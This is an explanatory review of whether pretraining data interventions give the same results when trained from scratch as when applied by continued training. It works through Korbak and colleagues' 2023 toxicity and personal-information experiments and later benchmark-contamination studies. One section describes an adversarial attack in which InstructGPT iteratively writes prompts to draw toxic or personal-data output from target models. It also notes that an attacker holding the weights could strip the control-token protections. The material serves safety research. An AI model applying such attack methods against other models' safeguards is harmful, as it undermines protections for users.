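# Pretraining data interventions tested both from scratch and by continued training

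## Two ways to test a change in pretraining data

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, most of it from the web. The contents of that collection affect how the finished model behaves, so researchers remove documents about dangerous subjects, add documents that show good conduct, or plant harmful ones to see what an attacker could achieve. To measure the effect of such a change, they can train a new model from random weights on the altered text. They can also take a model already trained on ordinary text and train it a little further on the altered text, which takes a small fraction of the compute. The two methods may not give the same answer, and a handful of studies since 2023 have tried the same change, or nearly the same change, both ways.

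### From random weights to an assistant

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The standard training objective, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write out in full, is the log-probability of each training document x under the model:

log p(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …

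Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the next token, given all the earlier tokens. Suppose a document reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.1 scores −2.3 at that position, and a model that gives it 0.9 scores −0.1. Training adjusts the weights, the model's billions of internal numbers, to raise the total over all documents. The formula doesn't account for truth or harm, so a line of abuse counts as much as a line of chemistry of the same length. This is why the choice of documents matters so much.

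The model trains on the collection in batches. After each batch, the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the weights, moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the batch more probable. The learning rate sets the size of that move and changes over the run according to a schedule. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion (6.9B) parameters, or weights, in batches of about 4.2 million tokens. In pretraining, the learning rate rose to 0.0003 over the first 1% of steps, then fell along a cosine curve to 0.000012. A common alternative is the warmup-stable-decay schedule, described in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays at its peak for a long stretch, then decays. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), the model's prediction error falls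 much faster during the decay than during the rest of training. The learning rate applied to a document can therefore be large or tiny, depending on when the document appears in training.

Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Resuming training exactly where it left off also requires the optimizer's state, a running record of recent updates. Several open model families include public checkpoints from the middle of pretraining. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses four of them: OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia. Without such releases, few groups outside the large companies could test a data change by continued training.

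Midtraining, also called annealing, now usually follows pretraining. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as a stage between general pretraining and supervised fine-tuning that uses cleaner, more knowledge-dense data and a decaying learning rate. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, midtraining on 100 billion, and a further stage for long documents. Tice and colleagues used 500 billion tokens for pretraining and 50 billion for midtraining. For midtraining, they raised the learning rate again to 0.000225 and let it fall to zero.

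At this point the developer has a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training teaches it to do so, typically with supervised examples of good conversations and then with pairs of better and worse answers. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) writes the sequence as nested functions, in effect post(mid(pre(random weights))). Each stage starts from the weights produced by the one before it, and the developer can change the data at any stage.

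The length of a training run is hard to interpret without the model's size. A widely used guideline, called Chinchilla after the model in the paper that proposed it, is that compute-optimal training uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) counts training in multiples of that amount. The 550B tokens used by Tice and colleagues are about four times the Chinchilla amount for their model.

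### Where a continued run can start

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) distinguishes controlled pretraining experiments (from-scratch runs) from continual pretraining experiments (continued runs). A from-scratch run starts from random weights and has the data intervention in place from the first token. A continued run takes a checkpoint trained without the intervention and trains it further with the intervention.

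That checkpoint can come from three places. An intermediate checkpoint comes from the middle of pretraining, and a researcher who has the optimizer's state can continue the original schedule from there. Korbak and colleagues started from models that had seen 50% or 90% of their training data, but they reset the learning rate.

A run can also start where midtraining begins. The developer raises the learning rate at this point anyway, so the treated and untreated models both go through the same change. Tice and colleagues trained one set of models this way, adding the new documents only to the midtraining data.

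The last option is to start from a finished base model, the kind most people can download. Its learning rate has already fallen to zero or close to it, so training it further requires raising the rate again, which didn't happen in the original training. Tice and colleagues also did this, training finished base models on another 1B tokens and raising the rate to 0.000225. Half of those tokens were new synthetic documents and half were replay, meaning earlier training data mixed in to limit forgetting.

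### What the cheaper design saves

Tice and colleagues estimate that a complete run of their 6.9B-parameter model takes about 20,000 chip-hours on H100s, Nvidia's data-centre processors, and costs about $35,000 at $1.75 an hour. The remaining figures here are calculated from theirs. If the 20,000 chip-hours are spread evenly over 550B tokens, a continued run of 1B tokens takes about 36 chip-hours and costs about $64. At 4.2 million tokens a batch, that run updates the weights about 240 times, compared with about 131,000 times for all of base-model training.

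The estimate is rough because the 20,000 hours include post-training, and it leaves out writing the synthetic documents. A researcher who wants to compare finished assistants also has to repeat post-training for every variant, which then accounts for most of the compute. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the supervised stage ran for about 4B tokens, or 145 hours if time scales with tokens, and the preference stage took 5 hours on six B200s, a newer chip. The total is still only about 1% of the compute needed to train a new model.

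Two training runs that differ only in their random seed produce slightly different models, so researchers have to repeat a run to learn how much the results vary. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of pretraining kept them from doing so. From-scratch results therefore often come from a single model, while a group with the same budget could repeat a short continued run dozens of times.

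### What a fair pair holds fixed

A paired comparison consists of a from-scratch run and a continued run of the same intervention, scored on the same measure against an untreated baseline. For the starting point to be the only difference, the two runs need the same data, dose (the number of training tokens that carry the intervention), total token count, learning-rate schedule and evaluation. They also need an untreated control with the same amount of training.

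These conditions conflict. For example, a from-scratch run of 100B tokens with 1% of the text treated has a dose of 1B treated tokens. A continued run that starts from the 90B checkpoint has only 10B tokens left if the total is to stay the same. Over those 10B tokens, keeping the treated share at 1% cuts the dose to 0.1B, while keeping the dose at 1B raises the share to 10%. Keeping both the share and the dose requires another 100B tokens of training, which brings the total to 190B and means the continued run no longer saves compute over training from scratch.

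Korbak and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so starting the intervention later meant a smaller dose. Their interventions use a score for every piece of training text, so the dose is all the text the model reads after the intervention begins: 3.32B tokens from scratch, and 1.66B or 0.3B in the continued runs. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the from-scratch models read about 5.5B synthetic tokens, roughly 1% of their data. The continued runs on finished base models used only 0.5B, but that was half of the text in those runs. A difference between a from-scratch model and a continued one could come from the dose, the concentration or the timing, and the results alone don't show which.

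The learning rate is easier to overlook. Korbak and colleagues took unusual care to give their continued runs the same batches in the same order as the from-scratch runs. But they also reset the learning rate schedule, as is standard in fine-tuning, and searched separately for the best learning rate and batch size for each task and objective.

Published designs are weakest in their untreated controls. A base model trained on another 1B tokens at a raised learning rate will change somewhat even if the tokens are ordinary. Isolating the effect of the intervention requires training a second copy for just as long on untreated text and comparing the two. None of the base models for which Tice and colleagues tabulate misalignment rates received the extra 1B tokens without the synthetic documents. The available baseline is the model before the extra training, so the measured change combines the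 effect of the documents with the effect of further training.

*Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that addresses most of these problems. They restore an OLMo 2 checkpoint together with its optimizer state, edit selected documents in the batches that originally came next, and replay those batches in their original order at the original learning rate. The control is a replay of the same batches without the edit. Even identical replays came out slightly different, which they attribute to training being spread over many processors, so they ran each condition three to five times. Their edits covered only 150 to 500 steps, early in pretraining, and they scored the model straight afterwards, so they did not measure how much of an effect would survive to the end of training.

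### The share reproduced

Studies report their results in different units, among them toxicity scores, accuracy points and rates of misaligned answers. One way to put them on a common footing is to ask how much of the from-scratch effect the continued run recovered. The share reproduced is a measure defined for this reference, and none of the studies reports it:

share reproduced = (continued run − its baseline) ÷ (from-scratch run − its baseline)

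As an invented example, suppose an untreated model gives harmful answers to 40% of test questions, and a from-scratch run on improved data lowers this to 10%, a change of 30 points. If a continued run on the same data reaches 25%, it has moved 15 points, so the share reproduced is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%. If it reaches 4%, it has moved 36 points and the share is 120%, which overstates the effect of training on the same data from the start. If it ends at 46%, it has moved 6 points in the wrong direction and the share is −20%.

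The missing control can distort this figure badly. In the earlier example, the continued run fell from 40% to 25%. If a second copy trained for equally long on ordinary text would have fallen to 34%, the intervention caused only 9 of those 15 points, and the share drops from 50% to 30%.

The share is also useful only alongside the raw scores. When the from-scratch effect is small, such as a drop in harmful answers from 40% to 38%, a continued run that reaches 36% has a share of 200%, although both changes may be noise. When the from-scratch run lowers harmful answers to 1%, no continued run can have a share much above 100%, however strong its effect.

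### Exact pairs, near pairs and comparisons across papers

The two tests match exactly when one paper applies the same intervention to the same collection of text, both from scratch and by continued training, and any reduction in dose comes only from starting the intervention later. Korbak and colleagues come closest to this, but resetting the learning rate introduces a second difference.

In a near pair, one paper still reports both runs, but the dose or the data differ for other reasons. In the contamination study by Bordt and colleagues, the from-scratch models use the GPT-3 architecture and the filtered web collection FineWeb-Edu, while the continued runs start from OLMo checkpoints and use OLMo's own data. The inserted test questions also differ. The from-scratch runs use held-out questions as the baseline, and the continued runs use the model's own accuracy before contamination. Bordt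 and Pawelczyk use one model family throughout, but their single from-scratch run contains ten interventions spread over the whole of training. Their continued runs concentrate the data of one experiment at a time into a few steps, to check whether the experiments interfere with each other.

Comparisons across papers are the weakest evidence. For example, one could compare Bordt and Pawelczyk's from-scratch contamination result in OLMo-2 with the continued OLMo-7B run in the earlier contamination paper. Effects in the same direction would be some evidence that the two methods agree, but the share of the effect reproduced, if calculated from those two results, would mostly reflect differences between the papers.

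| Study | Change to the data | From-scratch run | Continued run | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | Human-preference scores on all text | 124M parameters, 3.32B tokens | Same model, from 50% and 90% checkpoints | Exact pair |
| Bordt and colleagues | Benchmark questions inserted | GPT-3-style models, 124M to 1.6B parameters | OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B checkpoints | Near pair |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Ten experiments, including contamination and poisoning | OLMo-2 models, 179M to 2.7B parameters | OLMo-2-1B checkpoint after 210B tokens | Near pair |
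| Tice and colleagues | Synthetic documents about AI behaviour | 6.9B parameters, 5.5B synthetic tokens | Same size, 0.5B synthetic tokens during or after midtraining | Near pair |

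## 2023: Human feedback from the first token or only near the end

Of the paired designs covered here, the one from Korbak and colleagues is the oldest and has the fewest stray differences between its two halves. At the time, the usual way to improve a language model's behaviour was to pretrain it on whatever the web contained and correct it afterwards. Korbak and colleagues doubted that the correction went deep, because large models tend to retain what they learned in pretraining. Earlier work had found that deleting the offending text before training considerably reduced the model's ability, so they kept the text, scored every piece of it, and changed what the model learned from the low-scoring pieces. They then tried the same thing on models that had already completed half or nine tenths of their training in the ordinary way.

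### Three scorers

The "human feedback" in the study came from software, because people could not read billions of tokens. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues split each document into sentences and scored them with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. For personal information, the tool Scrubadub searched each sentence for names, addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and similar details, and the score was the number of hits per character. For Python style, a checker counted violations of PEP8, the language's style guide, per character of code. The reward, R, is the negative of each score, so clean text has a reward at or near zero and worse text has a lower one.

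Each task had its own set of models, all with the 124M-parameter architecture of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Every model was trained on 3.32B tokens. These came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, a large public text collection, for the toxicity and personal-information models, and from 1.5 million Python files for the style models.

To evaluate a model, the researchers had it write 4,096 short texts with no prompt, ran the same scorer over them, and averaged the results to get a misalignment score, where lower is better. A score of 0.0013 for personal information means roughly 1.3 detected items per 1,000 characters. The score measures only how often a model produces unwanted text unprompted, not whether it could produce such text.

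The evaluation is somewhat circular, because Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the finished models. A model can lower its score by writing less toxic text or by writing toxic text that Detoxify misses. The models trained from scratch saw the most Detoxify labels, so they had the most opportunity to learn what it misses. This could explain some of their advantage, but the results don't show how much.

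For general ability, their main measure was the distance between the model's predictions and those of GPT-3, a much larger model. They sampled N = 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and computed

distance ≈ (1/N) × the sum over all samples x of log [p_GPT-3(x) ÷ p(x)]

where p(x) is the probability that the small model gives to the text. A small distance means that the two models predict similar text. As they point out, this favours models that learned to imitate the web without restriction, as GPT-3 did. They therefore added ordinary benchmarks as well.

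### Six training objectives

Take a document x made up of segments x¹, x², …, xⁿ, which are sentences in prose and lines in code. Ordinary training maximises the log-probability of the whole document:

L(x) = log p(x)

Filtering uses the same formula but sets it to zero for documents with a poor average reward:

L(x) = log p(x) if [R(x¹) + … + R(xⁿ)] ÷ n > t, and 0 otherwise

Here t is a threshold the researcher picks. Documents that score below t have no influence on the weights, so in practice Korbak and colleagues removed them. They kept the token budget the same by training on the remaining documents several times.

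Conditional training keeps every document and puts a label in front of every segment:

L(x) = log p(c¹, x¹, c², x², …, cⁿ, xⁿ), where cⁱ is "good" if R(xⁱ) ≥ t and "bad" otherwise

The labels are two control tokens added to the vocabulary. If a document thanks someone for a recipe and then insults them, the model learns to predict a good token, the thanks, a bad token and the insult, in that order. To generate text later, the researchers prompt the model with the good token, and it continues with the kind of sentence that followed that token in training. They left the labels off a random 1% of sentences because this slightly improved the model's ability.

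Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, his doctoral thesis, describes the result as an application of Bayes' rule:

p(x | good) ∝ p(x) × p(good | x)

The first factor, p(x), is the ordinary distribution of web text, and the second is the probability that the scorer would approve of a given piece. A checkpoint from ordinary training already estimates p(x) fairly well, so a continued run only has to learn which text goes with which label. The formula doesn't depend on when the labels are introduced, so with enough training both designs should approach the same target. Any gap between them has to come from the training process.

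The thresholds were strict. For personal information and Python style, t was zero, so a single detection gave a segment the bad token. Asked about toxic output, Korbak and colleagues said they had tended to label only about the safest 5% of sentences as good. If those sentences were of average length, the from-scratch toxicity model was trained on about 166M tokens of text labeled good, out of 3.32B.

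The other three objectives were less successful. Unlikelihood training raises the probability of segments above the threshold, as in standard training, and lowers the probability of each token in segments below it. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), so segments with higher reward R count more, and β controls how much more. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting the model's predicted reward at that point from R.

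Filtering and conditional training are strictly changes to the data. In the code that Korbak and colleagues released, both use the standard loss function and differ only in the training text. The other three methods change the loss function, so they provide less direct evidence about the effects of altering pretraining data.

### Starting at 50% and at 90%

For the continued runs, Korbak and colleagues took checkpoints from the ordinary models and trained them further with each of the five feedback objectives. Checkpoints taken at 1.66B tokens were trained for another 1.66B, and those taken at 2.97B for about another 300M. Across three tasks, that makes 30 continued runs to compare with 18 models trained from scratch. The team also tried reinforcement learning, then a popular method for training assistants, on the ordinary models, but left it out because its results were not competitive with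 those of the simpler objectives.

Even the shorter of these runs was long for fine-tuning. It used about 10% of the training budget, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% in the contemporary fine-tuning studies cited in the paper. The study therefore provides little evidence about brief corrections at the end of training, which would presumably have done worse.

The continued and from-scratch runs used the same training data, but their learning rates and batch sizes were tuned separately and ended up quite different. For conditional training on personal information, the learning rate was 0.0005 from scratch and 0.0001 in the longer continued run, while the batch size rose from 64 to 128. For Python style, the learning rate fell from 0.0008 to 0.0001 and the batch size again doubled. The continued models therefore received half as many updates per token as the from-scratch models.

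Tuning each design is a sensible way to find out how well it can do, but a poor way to isolate the effect of the starting point. The criterion for choosing the learning rate also matters. The from-scratch runs used the rate that gave the lowest training loss, which measures how well the model predicts text, not how toxic its own writing is. If the continued runs used the same criterion, it could have favoured a low rate that preserved the model's existing predictions over a higher one that would have changed its behaviour more.

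### What the scores show

Ordinary training ended with a toxicity score of 0.0141, and conditional training from scratch ended at 0.0011, about 13 times lower. The score was still falling when the data ran out. Neither continued run of conditional training matched it, and Korbak and colleagues describe the from-scratch result as much more effective. They show the continued runs' toxicity scores only as curves, without printing the values.

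How large such a gap looks depends on how it is measured. The from-scratch run lowered toxicity by 0.0130. A hypothetical continued run that ended at 0.0022 would produce output twice as toxic as the from-scratch model's, yet it would have reproduced 92% of the improvement (0.0119 ÷ 0.0130). When an intervention removes nearly all of a problem, a continued run can reproduce most of the improvement and still leave several times as much of the problem behind. The ratio of the final scores is more useful to a developer who cares about rare failures, while the share of the improvement reproduced is more useful to a researcher who wants to know whether an intervention works at all.

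The numbers for personal information are more complete. Conditional training from scratch reached 0.0013, the longer continued run 0.0018, and the shorter one 0.0023. The paper does not name the objective behind the two continued scores, but the passage is about the best objective. The paper and the thesis both give the shorter run's budget as 3.3B tokens. This must be a misprint for about 330M, since 3.3B is the whole training budget and the captions give 330M for the same run.

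Turning these scores into shares requires the ordinary model's score, which again appears only as a curve. Korbak and colleagues give an indirect clue when they write that feedback during pretraining was "two to three times more effective" than the short continued run. The final scores differ by a factor of only 1.8 (0.0023 against 0.0013). If the phrase refers instead to the size of the improvement, the ordinary model must have scored between 0.0028 and 0.0033. The table gives the shares at both ends of that range, and at 0.0050 in case this reading is wrong.

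| Run | Tokens with feedback | Score | Share if baseline is 0.0028 | Share if baseline is 0.0033 | Share if baseline is 0.0050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 3.32B | 0.0013 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Continued from 50% | 1.66B | 0.0018 | 67% | 75% | 86% |
| Continued from 90% | about 0.3B | 0.0023 | 33% | 50% | 73% |

Under any of these assumptions, the continued runs improved the score but understated the effect. The shorter run had about a tenth of the feedback and reproduced well over a tenth of the improvement.

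The advantage of training from scratch is least clear for Python style. From-scratch conditional training still had the best score, but Korbak and colleagues claim a significant gap only for toxicity and personal information. They don't explain the difference. Style may be a shallow property of text, and a model that has read a billion tokens of Python has seen many well-formatted lines, so it may need little further training to favour them. If so, continued training would be a better substitute for training from scratch when the intervention requires less change to the model, but one task out of three is weak evidence for this.

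It is also unclear how much these scores would vary between repeated runs. Korbak and colleagues released one pretrained model for each combination of task and objective, and the paper's error bars cover repeated fine-tuning and repeated attacks on the same model. The difference between 0.0141 and 0.0011 is too large to be explained by variation between runs. The difference between 0.0013 and 0.0018 could more easily be, although the scores fall in the expected order.

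### Every objective, both ways

An appendix compares all five objectives after pretraining and after continued training. Korbak and colleagues report that training from scratch tends to have a larger advantage for objectives that reduce the misalignment score more. They take this as further support for starting early.

The pattern is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the gap between from-scratch and continued training would grow with the size of the effect even if continued runs always reproduced the same share of it. If that share were 70%, an objective that lowers the score by 0.010 from scratch would lower it by 0.007 in a continued run, a gap of 0.003. For an objective that lowers the score by 0.001 from scratch, the gap would be only 0.0003. The two regression objectives barely improved on ordinary training even from scratch, so continued runs had little improvement to reproduce.

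The comparison is more encouraging for using continued runs to choose between methods. Conditional training did well in both designs, so a team that could only do continued runs would probably have seen its promise. One reader of the post by Korbak and colleagues proposed a similar workflow, in which developers test scorers and settings by fine-tuning and then use the best ones in a full pretraining run. The researchers replied that once somebody has scored a collection, any number of models can train on the labels without further scoring.

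### Filtering from the start and filtering late

Filtering is the intervention that developers most often apply to real pretraining data. In training from scratch, it ranked first or second on every task at reducing unwanted text, and it beat conditional training on Python style. Its scores for unwanted text kept falling throughout the run, as they did with conditional training.

For filtering, Korbak and colleagues said in a reply to readers that they kept the best-scoring 25% of documents and went through them about four times. (The released code labels the filtered models "median", which would suggest half the documents and two passes.) Unlike an ordinary model, a filtered model was therefore never trained on the rejected documents and was trained repeatedly on the accepted ones. Either difference could explain any loss of ability.

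Filtering did worst of all the objectives on distance from GPT-3 in two of the three tasks, personal information and Python style. Its disadvantage looks smaller on benchmarks. Korbak and colleagues fine-tuned the toxicity and personal-information models on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, with three restarts each. The table gives the average scores, where higher is better.

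| Objective, from scratch | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted regression | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted regression | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with random weights, fine-tuned on the same tasks, scored 53.4, which gives a floor for comparison. Filtering lowered a pretrained model's score by about a point, with standard deviations of about 0.5 to 0.7 points for the models involved. The drop was clearer when the models predicted the last word of a passage without any fine-tuning. Filtering lowered accuracy on that task, while conditional training slightly raised it. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, filtering did better than conditional training and was the only feedback objective to match ordinary training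 when each model had 100 attempts at a problem. Filtering for tidy Python therefore moved the model further from the reference model's predictions without reducing the number of problems it solved within 100 attempts.

Filtering from scratch keeps the model from ever training on the rejected documents, whereas a continued model has already trained on unfiltered text for 1.66B or 2.97B tokens. The filtering objective is zero for a rejected document, so nothing in it directly lowers that document's probability. Further training on cleaner text can only gradually weaken what the model learned earlier. The amount of repetition also changes. If the best quarter of the documents holds about 0.83B tokens, the longer continued run goes through them twice and the shorter one covers little more than a third of them.

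Korbak and colleagues plot the scores for continued filtering but do not discuss them separately. They do report that no continued run, whatever its objective, matched conditional training from scratch. They also report that the advantage of training from scratch tended to grow with an objective's strength, so filtering should show one of the larger gaps. The study gives GLUE scores only for the from-scratch models. For the continued models, its only measure of ability is the distance from GPT-3, plotted for the longer run. It is therefore hard to judge from this study whether late filtering, which takes less compute, also does less harm to ability.

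### Adversarial prompts

Unprompted writing is an easy test, so Korbak and colleagues also used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to attack their models with prompts. In each round, they drew four prompts from a pool, favouring those that had produced the worst responses so far, and asked InstructGPT for 20 similar ones. The target model answered each new prompt 512 times, and the scorer graded the answers. They ran ten rounds and repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model.

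Conditional training from scratch was always more robust than the continued run that used feedback only at the end, and tended to be more robust than the one that started using it halfway. The clearest example is personal information, where the from-scratch model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a continued model had after one. The reported difference is significant for toxicity and personal information but, again, not for Python style.

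The designs rank in the same order under attack as without a prompt, with the from-scratch model ahead in both tests for toxicity and personal information. If continued training had taught the model to begin politely but left it as easy to provoke as before, the unprompted scores would have made that design look better than it was.

None of the models was completely safe, and scores were still rising after ten rounds for every objective. Conditional training also compares less well on the worst single prompts listed than on the averages. On toxicity, the worst prompt for the ordinary model scored 0.96 and the worst for the conditional model scored 0.16. On personal information, however, the conditional model's worst prompt scored 0.058, against 0.036 for the ordinary model. That prompt was a list of email addresses, which the conditional model evidently continued.

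The conditional models also had two protections that an attacker with the weights could remove. During the attacks, the researchers put the good token before each prompt and set the probability of the bad token to zero. Models tended to write toxic text when Korbak and colleagues started them with the bad token instead. A reader suggested deleting that token before releasing a model, and the researchers thought one could also block the corresponding direction in the model's internal activity.

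### Early start, larger dose or unfamiliar tokens

From these results, Korbak and colleagues conclude that training good behaviour from the outset is more effective than letting a model learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. In their post on the work, they call this idea the Fresh Start Hypothesis, which holds that desirable behaviour is easier to learn than undesirable behaviour is to forget. They acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it. Their main support is that language models keep much of their training data even while learning new tasks, and that larger models keep more. They add that this retention may not carry over to training that actively rewards forgetting, as theirs does.

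The paper's results section ends with a different explanation, that alignment "is closely tied to the quantity of human feedback" a model receives. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the amount of feedback from the effect of introducing it early.

The three scores for personal information show how little can be settled this way. Cutting the feedback from 3.32B tokens to 1.66B raised the score by 0.0005, and cutting it further to about 0.3B raised it by another 0.0005. If every billion tokens of feedback has the same effect, the second cut should have raised the score by about 0.0004, because it removed slightly less feedback than the first. The amount of feedback would then explain nearly all of the damage. It is closer to how training usually behaves, and to the power-law-like curves that Korbak and colleagues describe, to assume that every doubling of the feedback has the same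 effect. The second cut amounts to almost two and a half halvings, so a single halving should have raised the score by about 0.0002. On this assumption, more than half of the damage from starting at the midpoint came from something other than the amount of feedback, because the first cut was a single halving and raised the score by 0.0005.

The explanation could be a handicap specific to conditional training rather than the difficulty of forgetting. In a continued run, the model has to learn two tokens it has never seen. Their internal representations start out untrained, and the model has to learn when to predict them. Korbak and colleagues report that adding the tokens temporarily made the model worse. A setback of the same length takes up a much larger share of the run of about 300M tokens than of the 1.66B-token run.

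The strict toxicity threshold makes a poor score from the short run even weaker evidence about what late feedback can do. If 5% of the run's text carried the good token, the model saw only about 15M tokens of approved text, some of it while still recovering from the change in vocabulary. Models trained from scratch also have to learn the control tokens, but they do so while learning everything else, before they have settled predictions that the new tokens could disrupt.

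Filtering, unlikelihood and the two regression methods need no new tokens, so comparing the designs on these methods helps show how much this handicap matters. If the tokens caused the whole gap between designs, filtering should have no gap. The reported trend, in which stronger objectives have larger gaps, suggests that it does have one. The control tokens probably explain part of the deficit in conditional training, and more of it in the shorter run than in the longer one.

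The word "unlearn" fits filtering, where the from-scratch model has read little of the unwanted text and the continued model has read a lot, but it fits conditional training badly. A conditional model trained from scratch reads every toxic sentence in the collection and learns to predict it after a token that marks it as bad, so models trained either way can still write such text. The continued model has to learn to separate toxic text from the rest after training on a billion or more tokens of the two mixed together without labels. This may well be harder than learning the separation from the start, but it is a different problem from forgetting.

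The cleanest test in the study is in a plot at the end of the appendix. For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues compared a model that had conditional training for its first 1.6B tokens and ordinary training for the rest with a model that had the same two halves in the opposite order. The amount of feedback is nearly equal, so only the order differs. A better result from early feedback would have been direct evidence for starting from scratch, and the opposite result would have counted against it. They present the curves without discussing them and draw their conclusion from the runs with unequal amounts of feedback. The comparison also has a complication, since a model that finishes on unlabelled text may lose the association between the good token and good text, whatever else it retains.

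A convincing comparison would need a control run with the same learning-rate reset but no intervention, and a continued run long enough to apply as much of the intervention as the from-scratch run. It would also add the control tokens to the vocabulary early, so that they were not new to the model when continued training began. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have more directly varied when an intervention starts.

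The effect of model size is also an open question, since all of these models have 124M parameters, which was tiny even by 2023 standards. Korbak and colleagues said they were not sure whether the results would hold for models with billions of parameters, but they saw the steady improvement with more data as weak evidence that the method would also scale with model size. The observation that larger models forget less suggests that the gap between the designs would widen with size, but this can't be tested with models of only one size.

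### Control tokens on part of the data

Labelling every sentence of a modern pretraining collection is a large job, but it is feasible because the scorer can be far smaller than the model being trained. It may also be unnecessary, since Korbak and colleagues mention that the developers of PaLM 2, Google's 2023 language model, got good results on toxicity with control tokens on only a fraction of the pretraining data.

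This casts some doubt on the dose explanation, that the continued runs fell short because they had only half or a tenth of the feedback. If a fraction of the labels is enough, the number of labelled tokens can't be the only thing that matters. However, a fraction of PaLM 2's data could still be far more text than the 3.32B tokens in the earlier study. The result also comes from a single, much larger model and concerns how much of the data carried labels, so it does not show whether the same labels would have worked as well if they had appeared only near the end of training.

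## 2024 to 2026: Test questions added to the training data

Benchmark questions are public, and copies end up on the web pages that developers use for training. This contamination inflates scores because a model can answer a question from memory without having the skill it is meant to test. To measure the inflation, researchers have deliberately added test questions to the training data, both when training models from scratch and when continuing to train existing models.

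Contamination experiments allow a cleaner comparison of training from scratch and continued training than the human-feedback experiments of 2023, in which the same classifier labelled the training text and graded the finished models. Researchers know exactly which text they added and how many times, and they expect higher scores on the added questions and no change on the rest. If they split a benchmark at random and add only one part to the training text, the difference in accuracy between the two parts is the effect of contamination. They don't need a separate untreated model, so chance differences between training runs matter less.

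Comparing added test questions with held-out ones only works if training on the added questions doesn't help a model answer the held-out ones. Bordt and colleagues, who tested models both from scratch and by continued training, found near-duplicate questions in every common benchmark they inspected. One benchmark has two questions about how to close a cabinet, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". They removed near-duplicates by approximate text matching, which left about 44,000 questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks. To check the filtering, they compared a heavily contaminated model with a clean one on 10,000 questions that neither had been trained on. The contaminated model scored 42.2% and the clean one 41.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

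### Copies spread over the whole run

For their from-scratch runs, Bordt and colleagues trained models with 124M to 1.6B parameters and scattered the questions at random through the training text. Some questions appeared 4 times, others 12, 32 or 144 times. (One passage of the paper gives 36 instead of 32.) The option to which a model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models trained on the compute-optimal 20 tokens per parameter.

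| Model | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350M | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774M | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6B | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Adding four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the two largest models' scores by almost 16. With 144 copies, every model answered nearly all the questions correctly, so their scores could differ only slightly.

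The larger models in this table also trained on more text, so the researchers ran further experiments that changed one thing at a time. When every model trained on the same 7B tokens, four copies gave the 124M model a 5-point advantage and the 1.6B model a 20-point advantage. The 350M model gained 11, 25, 44 and 51 points as the number of copies rose from 4 to 144. Adding ordinary text reduced the advantage. Twelve copies gave the 124M model 18 points when it trained on twice the compute-optimal amount of text, but no measurable advantage when it trained on 15 times that amount.

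The doses are tiny compared with those in other data interventions. One copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.5M of the 774M model's 15.5B training tokens, or 0.003%. Bordt and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from the result for four copies, that a single copy could still raise accuracy by up to 3 points. They left single copies out of the main experiments because such small differences were hard to tell from noise.

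### What happens after the last copy

The advantage may have disappeared in the longest run because the copies were too thinly spread for the model to learn them, or because the model learned them and then forgot them. Bordt and colleagues tested this by training the 124M model on the compute-optimal amount of text (2.5B tokens), placing all the copies in the next 2.5B tokens, and then continuing with clean text. After 2.5B tokens of clean text, every level of contamination still raised accuracy. After five times that amount, none did, including 144 copies.

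Training on clean text removed the model's advantage on the inserted questions only when that text was new. When the researchers repeated the same 100M tokens, the advantage shrank at first but then settled above zero. Without weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, the advantage faded somewhat more slowly but still substantially.

This run started from random weights, but it is effectively a continued run. When the window opens, the model has not yet seen the added test questions, so stopping there and resuming later with the same optimizer state and schedule would give essentially the same model. The two designs are therefore equivalent for an intervention confined to a short window. They differ when the from-scratch run spreads its copies over all of training, or when the continued run changes the learning rate or stops soon after the last copy.

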